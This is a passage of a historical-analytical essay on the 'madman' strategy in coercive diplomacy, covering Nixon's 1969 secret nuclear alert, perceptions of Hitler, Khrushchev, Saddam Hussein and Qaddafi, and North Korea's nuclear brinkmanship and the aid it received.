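A paper from mid-September went further and included nuclear options. One was a "clean nuclear interdiction" of three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, which probably meant exploding low-yield bombs in the air to limit fallout. Another was a nuclear attack on two railroads from China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time Nixon's White House put nuclear options on paper. Planners write down many options that no president would approve, so the paper is better evidence of what the staff considered than of what Nixon meant to do. Anthony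 Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, sent back several questions, including what to do if the attacks failed.

Laird criticized a parallel plan by the Joint Chiefs, called Pruning Knife. He told Nixon that the Chiefs had not shown it would be decisive. He warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, and that Hanoi could live off its reserves and bring in supplies overland. He also expected demonstrations at home, especially because North Vietnam had done nothing new to provoke an attack.

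Opponents of the war had already called a nationwide protest, the Moratorium, for October 15, and another for mid-November. On September 29, Nixon told Kissinger that attacking between the two might produce "horrible results", and asked whether the attack could come before the first one instead. Kissinger said it could, but that moving it up would confuse the North Vietnamese and make it "look as if we tricked them". His ultimatum gave Hanoi until November 1 to comply, and he recognized the assurance problem that attacking before then would create.

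Nixon dropped the plan. The documentary that the National Security Archive introduced in 2023 credits the antiwar movement with forcing him to. Burr and Kimball, in their notes on the documents, write more cautiously that the protests helped shape the decision and that Laird's criticism very likely counted too. Nixon had told Hanoi, through several channels, that something terrible would happen on November 1, and he now had nothing planned for that date.

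### The secret alert

Nixon instead ordered a worldwide alert of American forces, including nuclear ones, under the name Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. The State Department devotes a chapter to it in the 2011 *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume on national security policy from 1969 to 1972. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to that volume, the alert had remained virtually unknown for many years. The journalist Seymour Hersh first brought it to wide attention in 1983.

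On about October 9, Wheeler learned that Kissinger wanted a plan to show Moscow that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), Wheeler ordered the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, to begin readiness measures at 8 a.m. local time on October 13. The measures were to be visible to the Soviets but "should not be threatening".

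The bombers stopped training flights and stood on the ground at higher readiness. They resumed flying on October 18 and stopped again from October 25. The Strategic Air Command left its long-range missiles out of the alert because they were always on high alert and a change would not have been noticeable. At sea, the Navy sent as many missile submarines on patrol as it could and moved ships into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. On October 20 the destroyer Orleck shadowed a Soviet freighter bound for Haiphong, while a small drone filmed the freighter's crew noticing it.

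A few days into the alert, *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* proposed further actions through October 30 that would look increasingly intense to the Soviets. The White House approved them all. They culminated in Giant Lance, which began on October 27. Suri describes 18 B-52s loaded with nuclear weapons racing from the western United States toward the Soviet border and flying for 18 hours. The orders that Burr and Kimball published directed the bombers to circle over eastern Alaska, which would have looked much less like an attack.

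The Joint Chiefs ended the alert early on October 30. Wheeler's memorandum had given that date two weeks earlier, though some accounts treat the end as sudden. The date was an odd choice, because anyone in Moscow who had connected the alert with Nixon's deadline would have seen American forces relax two days before it expired.

Kissinger's expectations were modest. The State Department's editors found that on October 20 he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that the chance of success was 30%. Eighty minutes later he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer it was 10%, adding that it had "no business succeeding, but it may".

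### What Moscow and Hanoi noticed

The Soviets noticed some of the alert. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests*, dated October 27, 1969, covers the unusual Soviet and Chinese military moves of the previous two weeks. For example, two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned around on October 21. The CIA thought they were probably reacting at least in part to the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but there had also been a coup in nearby Somalia that day, and the Soviets might have connected the American ships with it. The analysts found only one activity that seemed clearly related to the alert, and government censors have deleted its name. They saw no general alert in the Soviet Union, no comment in the press and nothing in diplomatic contacts.

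The evidence from the Soviet side is patchy and somewhat contradictory. The National Security Archive reports that no evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders knew of the alert, including in the memoirs of Dobrynin and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Seitz and Talmadge cite later interviews in which Soviet policymakers recalled noticing that some American forces had changed status but not knowing why. Both accounts could be true, because officers could have reported ship movements and grounded bombers without anyone in the Kremlin recognizing them as a threat about Vietnam.

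Dobrynin provides better evidence that Nixon's manner made an impression. After meeting the president on October 20, he reported to Moscow that Nixon was so emotional about Vietnam that he could not control himself even in front of a foreign ambassador. That is close to what a madman strategy is supposed to achieve. But Dobrynin attributed the outburst to Nixon's fear that the war would wreck his presidency as it had wrecked Johnson's. A president who is afraid of voters has a reason to get out of a war even on poor terms, so his distress gives the other side a reason to wait.

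Kissinger had hoped that Dobrynin's request for this meeting meant a "big break" on Vietnam, according to Haldeman's diary. Dobrynin had instead come to say that Moscow was ready to begin talks on limiting nuclear weapons. *The Nixon-Kissinger Madman Plan On Vietnam* (2008) quotes a passage in which Suri writes that Nixon and Kissinger believed their threats had made possible the arms-control deals of the early 1970s. It seems unlikely that the threats had this effect, because the two governments had been about to announce such talks in August 1968, before Nixon's election, when the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped them.

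Ho Chi Minh answered Nixon before the alert began. His letter, dated August 25, a week before his death, repeated that the Americans must withdraw and leave the Vietnamese to settle their own affairs. The North Vietnamese position in Paris didn't change in October, or in November after the deadline had passed and nothing had happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon thought, or may have missed the alert. Their lack of influence would have defeated the plan even if the alert had terrified them.

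The alert was also weak evidence of madness, because any cautious president could have ordered it. Nixon hid it from the public and from allies, told the military not to make it threatening, and left the formal alert level (DEFCON) unchanged. He had to be cautious because an open nuclear alert would have brought on the protests that had made him give up Duck Hook. Seitz and Talmadge add that he had long been known as a shrewd politician, a reputation that was hard to change in nine months as president.

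### Was it about China?

The alert may instead have been a signal to Moscow to leave China alone, rather than an attempt to make Nixon seem mad. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and by late summer American intelligence had reports that Moscow was considering an attack on China's nuclear installations. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. Nixon was following the military news closely. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that September records that he marked a report of a Soviet missile test and told Kissinger to keep a close eye on it.

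The State Department's historians had full access to the classified record but did not establish the purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes their finding that the documents offer "no definitive explanation". Even Wheeler wrote to Laird on November 6 that the operation's success was hard to measure because its objectives were unknown, and he suggested informing senior commanders next time.

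The argument that the alert was about China rests mainly on what Nixon and Kissinger said afterwards. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China, though he did not mention the alert by name. Nixon told *Time* in 1985 that he had to let the Soviets know he would not tolerate an attack on the Chinese. By then both men had much more interest in being remembered for the opening to China than for Vietnam.

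The evidence from 1969 suggests that the alert was about Vietnam rather than a Sino-Soviet border war. Haldeman wrote in his diary on October 17 that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to try to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. Kissinger's request to the Pentagon included November 1, the date in Nixon's ultimatum to Hanoi. His office kept intelligence on Soviet reactions in its Vietnam files, and the Navy followed ships bound for Haiphong, which had nothing to do with the border conflict. Beijing had announced on October 7 that it would hold border talks with Moscow, so the danger of war there seemed to be easing before the alert began. When Suri asked Kissinger why the administration had taken the risk, he answered that they needed to back up American threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam.

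This evidence doesn't rule out China as a second purpose, since the people who ordered the alert could have meant it to send two messages. There is no known document in which Nixon states his reasons. The government withheld three documents in full from the *Foreign Relations* volume and cut parts of others. But its historians had seen the complete record and still called the question open, so the censored passages probably don't contain the answer. If the alert was about China, it was an ordinary act of deterrence on behalf of another country, and its outcome is almost no evidence for or against the madman theory. Moscow did not attack China, but it might not have attacked even without the alert.

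### The danger of the display

Nixon and Kissinger's effort to make the Soviets imagine a nuclear disaster also made one somewhat more likely. The Strategic Air Command had given up routine flights with nuclear weapons in 1968, after a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. Giant Lance put armed bombers back in the air. They had to refuel in flight from tankers, and Suri points out that one twitch of the controls could have caused a collision. According to Seitz and Talmadge, the Strategic Air Command compromised some of its peacetime safety rules, several lapses followed, and one armed B-52 had a near-accident.

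They conclude that the alert significantly increased the chance of a nuclear detonation. That may be true compared with an ordinary week, but a crash would more probably have repeated what happened at Thule, where the bombs' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear detonation. An accident like that during a secret alert could still have been very dangerous if the Soviets had misread it.

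The Soviets could have misread the alert even without a crash. The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, an annual exercise in which commanders around the world rehearsed nuclear war. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned of a "hazardous situation" if the Soviets intercepted a practice message about using nuclear weapons while they could see real bombers standing down and ships going silent. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited High Heels to officials in the Washington area. Planners also ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory for fear of an incident. Despite these precautions, the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the October 20 meeting shows that Laird's staff was still preparing him to ask whether the risks were manageable, a week after the alert began.

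In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), the political scientist Scott Sagan and Suri studied how the orders changed as they went down the chain of command. They call the result "the worst of all worlds", both ineffective and dangerous, and the paper's summary describes the alert as "loosely coupled" to what the president had ordered. Officials fought some orders, ignored others, and often carried them out only in part. Wheeler, for instance, dropped the shadowing of Soviet ships to save money, until Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, had it put back. Commanders interpreted other orders more vigorously than the White House had asked, in ways that suited their own organizations.

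Secrecy made this worse. Wheeler asked commanders who did not know the operation's purpose to suggest measures for it, so they suggested things they already wanted to do or knew how to do. A leader who pretends to be reckless has to work through people who may not know it is a pretense. This would apply to a display with an AI system as much as to one with bombers.

### What Nixon won in Vietnam

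In 1969, Nixon and Kissinger hoped that threats would get Hanoi to withdraw its army from South Vietnam at the same time as the Americans left. By the end of the year this had failed. According to Burr and Kimball, the two men then decided to withdraw American troops gradually while building up the South Vietnamese army, and hoped that Nguyen Van Thieu's government in Saigon would last for a decent interval afterwards.

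Any argument that the strategy eventually worked has to rest on Nixon's later actions, when he used force instead of hinting at it. On April 30, 1970, he announced that American troops had entered Cambodia, the kind of move his opponents had thought he would not dare to make. It set off the largest student protests of the war, and National Guardsmen shot and killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Nixon withdrew the troops by the end of June. Hanoi gave up nothing important, and the concessions that followed came from Washington. In May 1971, Kissinger offered to set a date for an American withdrawal without insisting that North Vietnamese troops leave too.

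The events of 1972 are better evidence for the strategy. That spring North Vietnam invaded the South with most of its regular army. On May 8, Nixon announced that he was mining Haiphong, as Duck Hook had proposed three years earlier, and he stepped up the bombing of the North. He was due in Moscow for a summit two weeks later, and several of his advisers expected the Soviets to cancel it, but they went ahead with it. In October, Hanoi's chief negotiator, Le Duc Tho, dropped the demand that Thieu be removed before a ceasefire. This was a real concession, since North Vietnam had insisted on Thieu's removal for years, and it came after Nixon had shown that he would risk the summit to punish Hanoi.

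But Hanoi had other reasons to settle. Its offensive had stalled with enormous losses, and the mines and bombs were cutting off its supplies. Moscow and Beijing, its main suppliers, both wanted better relations with Washington. Nixon was about to win re-election easily, and might be harder to deal with afterwards. These reasons would have mattered even to a government that thought Nixon perfectly sane. The draft agreement also let Hanoi keep its troops in the South, which mattered more to it than Thieu's departure.

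Thieu rejected the draft, Kissinger asked for changes on his behalf, and the talks broke down in December. From December 18, B-52s bombed Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days, with a pause for Christmas, and North Vietnam shot down 15 of them. This bombing contributed more than any other to Nixon's reputation as a madman, and critics in the United States and Europe questioned his sanity. Negotiations resumed in January, and the parties signed the Paris agreement on January 27, 1973.

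The December 1972 bombing may well have brought Hanoi back to negotiations sooner. But the final terms differed only slightly from those Hanoi had accepted in October, before the B-52 raids, so any fear the raids caused gained Nixon very little. Thieu changed his position the most that winter, under pressure from Nixon, who promised him future support and threatened to sign without him.

Nixon's private conversations also show how far he had reduced his demands. On August 3, 1972, Kissinger told him that they needed a formula to hold things together for "a year or two", after which nobody would care about Vietnam. In October, Nixon told Haig that South Vietnam "doesn't have to survive forever". An opponent can reach a deal without being frightened if it waits while the other side reduces its demands. Hanoi could see that the number of American troops in Vietnam had dropped from about 540,000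 in early 1969 to about 24,000 by the end of 1972.

Nixon's defenders fall back on the argument that fear of what he might do next would have made Hanoi respect the agreement if Watergate had not ruined him. He had promised Thieu that he would respond with full force to any serious violation, and after the December bombing the promise was believable. But Congress cut off money for all American bombing in Indochina from August 15, 1973, and after that Nixon's state of mind made little difference to what he could do in Vietnam. Kissinger told his ambassador to Saigon in July 1974 that when he made the agreement he had thought "it might be a two-year thing". Saigon fell in April 1975, two years and three months after the signing.

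## Four leaders whom their adversaries thought mad

Nixon tried to seem mad, but in 1969 Moscow and Hanoi gave little sign of believing it. McManus picked four leaders whom foreign officials did call mad, often in private: Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi. Hitler got the territory he demanded, Khrushchev failed to push the Western powers out of Berlin, and the United States attacked Saddam and Qaddafi. McManus thinks the kind of madness that adversaries saw in each man helps explain why the outcomes differed.

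### Four kinds of madness

McManus sorts perceived madness in two ways. One is by how the leader decides. Some leaders calculate sensibly from extreme preferences, while others at least sometimes fail to weigh consequences at all, and might order an attack in a rage. The other is by how far the madness extends. She calls it situational if it is confined to one issue or has a particular trigger, and dispositional if it belongs to the leader's character and could show itself anywhere. Her predictions, and the leader she matched with each type, are as follows:

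| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Situational | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| Dispositional | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Qaddafi) |

A leader who would accept any loss to gain one province gives his target a clear choice between almost certain war if it refuses and probable peace if it gives in. A leader who loses his temper when defied also leaves compliant countries alone, but nobody knows whether a particular refusal will make him lose it. A target whose critical risk is 20% would give in to a fanatic who is 95% likely to attack and defy a hothead who is 15% likely to, though the hothead could still win something smaller. So McManus expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help, and a hot temper to help only against opponents who don't care much about what is at stake.

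She expects both dispositional types to do harm, because neither can offer safety in return for a concession. A conqueror who always wants more also gives his target a reason to fight him before further gains make him stronger.

For simplicity, McManus assumes that the target knows which type it faces. In 1938, that was much of what British ministers had to guess.

### Hitler and the Sudetenland

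Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938, both without a fight. He then demanded the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where most of its ethnic Germans lived, and threatened to invade if he didn't get it. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let him have it.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had complained at the start of that month that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man, "and he is half mad". His foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had told an American in August that Hitler was for all practical purposes a madman. But after meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his Cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". British officials were more worried by Hitler's values than by his reasoning. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, thought those values so abnormal that argument seemed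 useless. Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war.

They also hoped that Hitler's ambitions stopped at uniting Germans. Hitler told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he had no wish to bring people of other races into the Reich. In late September, Chamberlain assured his inner circle that Hitler was telling the truth. McManus acknowledges that Chamberlain may have exaggerated his confidence to win support for the agreement. Even so, Chamberlain evidently thought his colleagues needed convincing on this point before they would concede.

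Hitler's threat to invade was probably sincere, but his promise was deceptive. He gained by seeming more moderate in his aims than he was, so the episode shows the value of a false assurance at least as clearly as the value of seeming mad.

Britain had other reasons to settle. Its leaders feared German bombers, its rearmament was far from complete, and many people remembered the last war and thought the Sudeten Germans had a fair claim. The land belonged to Czechoslovakia, so giving it up did Britain little direct harm. A determined German leader whom everyone thought sane might well have got the same terms.

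Hitler's advantage lasted less than six months. On March 15, 1939, German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands, where most people were not German, so nobody could explain the move as uniting Germans. Two days later, in a speech in Birmingham, Chamberlain asked whether this was a step toward dominating the world by force. At the end of March he promised to help Poland defend its independence. Hitler's first demands on Poland were for the largely German city of Danzig and a route across the Polish Corridor, less than he had taken from Czechoslovakia. Poland refused, and when Hitler invaded in September, Britain and France declared war.

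Hitler's threats were at least as believable in 1939 as they had been the year before, but hardly anyone still believed his promises. British rearmament had made progress, which would have made the government firmer anyway, but that doesn't explain why its position changed so suddenly in March. A leader has trouble keeping a reputation for caring about only one thing, because each success starts to look like a step in a series.

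### Khrushchev and Berlin

In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to settle the status of West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. If they did not, he said, he would sign a treaty with East Germany that ended their military access to the city. They would then have to leave or risk war to stay.

John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council in 1956 that earlier Soviet leaders had mostly been "the chess-playing type", whereas Khrushchev was obviously drunk much of the time and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, called Khrushchev "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". Patrick Reilly, the British ambassador in Moscow, disagreed, telling Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that Khrushchev was a normal human being with a normal family life who had lost a son in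 the war. But after Macmillan visited Moscow in early 1959, Reilly worried that firmness over Berlin might provoke a "wild emotional reaction". According to McManus, no Western official thought Khrushchev was likely to start a war on a whim, which is why she classes his perceived madness as situational.

The British government wanted to recognize East Germany and negotiate a new agreement on access. Geography may explain this better than Khrushchev's temper, since Soviet weapons could reach Britain much more easily than the United States. President Eisenhower regretted that his country had committed itself so firmly to West Berlin, but thought that retreating would gravely damage its position in the world. The Western powers agreed to a conference of foreign ministers, which settled nothing, and Eisenhower invited Khrushchev to visit the United States. In September 1959 Khrushchev disavowed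 the ultimatum, having gained the talks and the visit while Western troops stayed in Berlin.

Khrushchev's temper may have hurt his chances with the British government, the one most inclined to compromise. During Macmillan's visit he gave a ferocious two-hour speech, which Time's *COLD WAR* called a crucial error of judgment of the kind Stalin used to make.

Khrushchev may also have retreated because of what he thought of Eisenhower. *A Reputation for Resolute Action* describes how he left the 1955 Geneva summit believing that Dulles, not the president, controlled the American side, and how this view shifted in the year before the ultimatum. If he came to see Eisenhower as determined and in charge, he had good reason to back down, whether or not Eisenhower thought him mad.

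In their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that Khrushchev, Nixon and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. They argue more generally that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for taking things from other countries, because a nuclear attack would do the attacker far more harm than a limited prize is worth. When Trump took control of more than 4,000 nuclear weapons, Sechser and Fuhrmann considered what he might try to do with them in *The Madman Myth* (2017).

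Seeming mad is supposed to solve this problem, so Khrushchev's failure counts against the theory. But the American records show that not everyone dismissed his threat as a bluff. The CIA director, Allen Dulles, expected him to back down, while Pentagon officials initially thought Soviet military action was likely. Eisenhower could have taken the threat seriously and still preferred the risk to a retreat.

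### How much an outburst reveals

The political scientist Seanon Wong has studied how diplomats judge one another in person. Negotiators have reasons both to reveal what they want and to misrepresent it, and in *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy* (2016) Wong looks to their emotions for part of the answer to this problem. *Stoics and Hotheads* (2019) examines the Berlin crisis and presents evidence that anger can influence the outcome of a dispute when a usually stoic leader shows it. Wong returned to face-to-face meetings in *Face-to-face with a madman* (2025).

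Bayes' rule shows why a leader's temperament should matter. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader would fight over some issue. A stoic shows anger on 80% of the issues he would fight over and only 5% of the others, so an outburst from him should raise the estimate to 80%. A hothead shows anger on 95% of the issues he would fight over and 80% of the others, so his outburst should raise it only to about 23%.

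Khrushchev was a hothead, and Western officials learned to discount his rages. A March 1959 State Department report argued that his mood swings were strategic, and Nixon agreed after visiting Moscow that July. This is a problem for any madman strategy, because a leader usually needs repeated outbursts to build a reputation for volatility, and each one makes the next less informative.

Yoon (2024) is more optimistic about anger. In *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, he argues that it makes threats more credible because an angry leader seems less sensitive to the losses from fighting. The two findings are compatible if most leaders keep their tempers most of the time.

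The target's own politics can also matter more than the threatener's state of mind. When Khrushchev renewed his demands on Berlin in 1961, Kennedy announced a major military buildup, even though the United States was already stronger and many Western policymakers thought the Soviet threat overblown. Wong (2023) attributes the buildup to a fear that Kennedy looked irresolute. Kennedy, his advisers, the press and allied governments worried more about this than about working out what Moscow intended. If Wong is right, a more convincing show of madness by Khrushchev would have made little difference.

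### Saddam Hussein and the inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to let United Nations inspectors dismantle its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998. In this case the United States was making the demands, so Saddam's reputation affected both his ability to deter an American attack and Washington's willingness to trust him if he complied.

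British defense intelligence wrote a psychological profile of Saddam Hussein in November 2002. Its analysts considered him "a judicious political calculator" who was not irrational but had a taste for risk and a distorted view of costs and benefits. He reportedly modeled himself on Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who had both captured Jerusalem. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that if threatened, he might prefer to die fighting to secure a place in history beside them. Such an assessment should help a leader deter an invasion. But President George W. Bush, who called Saddam a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box", concluded that he had to be removed from power.

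Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, later explained that Bush thought it was unacceptable to risk being drawn into a later war on Saddam's terms. An administration that expects a leader to break any settlement has little reason to accept his concessions.

Bill Clinton's administration had instead relied on containing Saddam. Its intelligence agencies judged that his first priority was the survival of his regime and noted that others had deterred him before. McManus describes this as a belief that Saddam's extreme preferences came more from his situation than from his disposition. It looks more like a belief that his preferences weren't very extreme, since most dictators put survival first.

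The evidence that the perception caused the war is weaker than the evidence that officials held it. Much of it comes from memoirs by people who had reason to defend the invasion. The British profile was written a year after Bush asked for a new war plan. American intelligence agencies never produced a joint assessment of the overall threat from Saddam in the years just before the war. Some officials may have come to see his ambitions as boundless because they already wanted to remove him. McManus lists other causes of the war, including the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the administration's interventionist ideology. Officials also wrongly believed that Iraq still had active weapons programs.

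### Qaddafi and Reagan

Qaddafi sponsored terrorist attacks abroad and claimed the Gulf of Sidra, a large bay on Libya's coast, as territorial water. American officials had doubted his sanity for years. In 1977, some at the State Department considered whether he had "finally gone totally insane". The CIA judged that he was "not controllable", and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, repeated a rumor that an incurable venereal disease gave him bouts of madness. Even a top official in Moscow, which sold him weapons, called him a madman.

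None of this won Qaddafi anything from Washington. Reagan sent the Navy into the gulf to defy his claim to it, which led to armed clashes. In April 1986, after a bombing at a West Berlin disco that American soldiers used, Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya. One target was the barracks where Qaddafi lived, and the White House had a statement ready calling his death "a fortunate by-product". Qaddafi survived and ruled for another 25 years.

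McManus argues that American officials wanted Qaddafi dead because they thought no bargain could reliably restrain him. The records partly contradict this. Reagan told the public that the strikes would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior", which makes sense only if Qaddafi weighed consequences. The CIA had also told Reagan that Qaddafi had a definite goal, a unified Arab state that would grow to include the whole Islamic world. In their memoirs, Reagan's officials justified the attack mainly by the need to protect America's reputation with other adversaries, a motive they would also have had against a terrorist sponsor they thought sane.

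Qaddafi's later conduct suggests that he could respond to incentives. In 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, he agreed to give up his programs for weapons of mass destruction. When a rebellion broke out in 2011, the Obama administration apparently made little effort to negotiate with him before joining the military intervention that helped overthrow him. McManus wonders whether officials still thought he could not be reasoned with, but little is known about what they said in private.

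### Why the cases are hard to compare

McManus chose each leader to represent one type, and she uses the cases to check whether her argument is plausible. With only one leader of each type, any other difference between the men could also explain what happened to them.

Military strength is the most serious rival explanation. Hitler and Khrushchev could have done their opponents far more harm than Saddam or Qaddafi could. Even someone who knew nothing about the leaders' sanity could have guessed that the United States would be more willing to attack Libya than to attack the Soviet Union. McManus answers that Washington invaded Iraq partly to stop Saddam from growing stronger, so extra strength might not have protected him. That is reasonable for a country still building its arsenal, but it is hard to imagine the same invasion if Iraq had already possessed a nuclear force like Khrushchev's.

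The leaders also used different methods. Hitler and Khrushchev made demands backed by threats, while Saddam and Qaddafi acted first and then tried to deter a response. McManus cites the political scientist Dan Altman's argument that acting first should be an advantage, because it leaves the other side to start the fighting. Since Saddam and Qaddafi failed anyway, she doubts that the difference in method explains the results.

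The better evidence comes from comparing different responses to the same leader. Britain gave way to Hitler in 1938 and went to war with him in 1939. Clinton contained Saddam and Bush invaded. In both cases, officials became more pessimistic about the extent of the leader's ambitions and less willing to live with him. Rearmament and September 11 may also explain the changes in policy, but the comparisons still support the claim that threats lose their value when the demands seem endless. The evidence that a hot temper can help is much weaker, because it rests on concessions over Berlin that the British were ready to make but the Americans refused.

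The cases are weaker evidence on whether a sane leader should pretend to be mad. All four men were dictators, and McManus leaves open whether a democratic leader could acquire the same reputation. MIT Center for International Studies' *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* includes Khrushchev and Qaddafi among the leaders who have tried the act, mostly without success. But McManus deliberately sets aside whether her leaders were acting, and her evidence on Qaddafi gives no particular reason to think he was. Khrushchev probably did stage some of his rages, and within a few years the Americans had begun to see through them.

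## What North Korea's brinkmanship has won

North Korea has been threatening its neighbors and the United States for longer than any of those four leaders held power. American news coverage has often presented the Kim family, which has ruled for three generations, as bizarre. *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (Wertz, 2018) reports that the vast majority of specialists instead see a ruthless, calculating regime that wants to survive. Successive American presidents have answered similar North Korean threats in different ways, which makes it somewhat easier to tell what the threats achieved.

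### Plutonium and fuel oil, 1993 to 1994

The first nuclear crisis came when North Korea was very weak. Moscow and Beijing had opened relations with South Korea and stopped subsidizing trade with the North, which was heading toward famine. But the North had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium, and international inspectors found signs that it might have secretly extracted enough for one or two bombs. When the inspectors asked to examine more sites in early 1993, Pyongyang refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal after talks with Washington. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading the reactor's spent fuel, from which it could extract more plutonium. It also said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and one of its negotiators told the South Koreans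 that Seoul could become a "sea of fire."

North Korea's threat to make plutonium was credible even if its leaders seemed rational, because a government that wants bombs gains by making them. Its threat of war was harder to believe, since it would have lost.

President Clinton said in November 1993 that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". By June 1994 his officials were considering tough sanctions or an attack. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal. The two governments signed the deal that October as the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Enigma of The North*, it was to get two reactors less suited to making weapons and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

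Clinton retreated from his earlier statement because the costs of enforcing it "were simply too high", according to the analyst Michael Mazarr, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*. That spring, American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days and cost more than $61 billion, according to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. The fuel oil eventually cost the United States about $400 million. On money alone, then, the critical risk was about 0.7%. If paying would prevent a war, Washington did better to pay even if it was 99% sure that refusing would be safe and thought nobody in Pyongyang was mad.

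The fuel deliveries continued for eight years but were often late, because Congress disliked the deal and was slow to fund it. Builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors in August 2002, but the consortium abandoned the project in 2006 after spending more than $1.5 billion, most of it South Korean. North Korea also suffered a lasting loss, because it never finished its own two larger reactors, which the CIA had thought could produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

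Scott Snyder, an American specialist on Korea who studied how Pyongyang bargained in these years, warned in *North Korea on the Edge* (2002) that the more Washington seems to want something, the more Pyongyang will charge for it. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that North Korea might be hiding a nuclear plant under a mountain. Pyongyang demanded compensation for letting anyone look. American inspectors went in the following May and found empty tunnels. American food aid that year came to almost 700,000 tons, more than three times the year before. Washington denied that it was paying for the visit, but North Korea seems to have been paid for access to the empty tunnels.

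### The same threat to a different president

In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly developing a second way to make a bomb, using enriched uranium. They reported that the North Koreans had admitted it, which Pyongyang later denied. President Bush stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted plutonium from the fuel rods it had kept in storage since 1994.

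Clinton had paid to prevent this. Bush refused to pay, although he had more reason than Clinton to believe the threat, since North Korea was already carrying it out. He thought the Agreed Framework had rewarded cheating, and he was about to invade Iraq.

On October 9, 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear device. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, with the support of China and Russia. Four months later, the United States agreed to a new deal in the Six-Party Talks, which also included South Korea and Japan. North Korea shut down Yongbyon and began disabling it. By December 2008, the Americans had shipped the 200,000 tons of fuel oil they had promised. They had also helped Pyongyang recover $25 million frozen in a Macau bank and taken the country off their list of state sponsors of terrorism.

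This deal is the best evidence that a provocation won concessions. Bush had resisted bargaining for years and gave way soon after the nuclear test. But his party had lost control of Congress in November 2006 and the war in Iraq was going badly, so he had reasons to want a diplomatic success anyway. The deal didn't last. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket and walked out of the talks when the Security Council condemned the launch. It tested another bomb in May.

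Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, list what the United States gave each year. Grouping their figures by the state of negotiations gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Period | State of negotiations | Food | Energy and dismantling | Total, with medical and other aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2002 | Agreed Framework in force | 538 | 401 | 945 |
| 2003–2006 | No working agreement | 67 | 2 | 70 |
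| 2007–2009 | Six-Party deal, then collapse | 99 | 191 | 294 |
| 2010–2011 | Talks in 2011, but no agreement yet | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Energy aid arrived while North Korea was limiting its nuclear program and stopped when it broke the limits. Between 2003 and 2006, when it was making plutonium and preparing its first test, it got almost none. More than half of the $1.3 billion in aid was food, much of it sent in response to a famine that killed 5% to 10% of the population, so it would be wrong to count the full amount as the proceeds of blackmail. Washington also cut food aid when Pyongyang restricted the foreign staff who checked where the food went.

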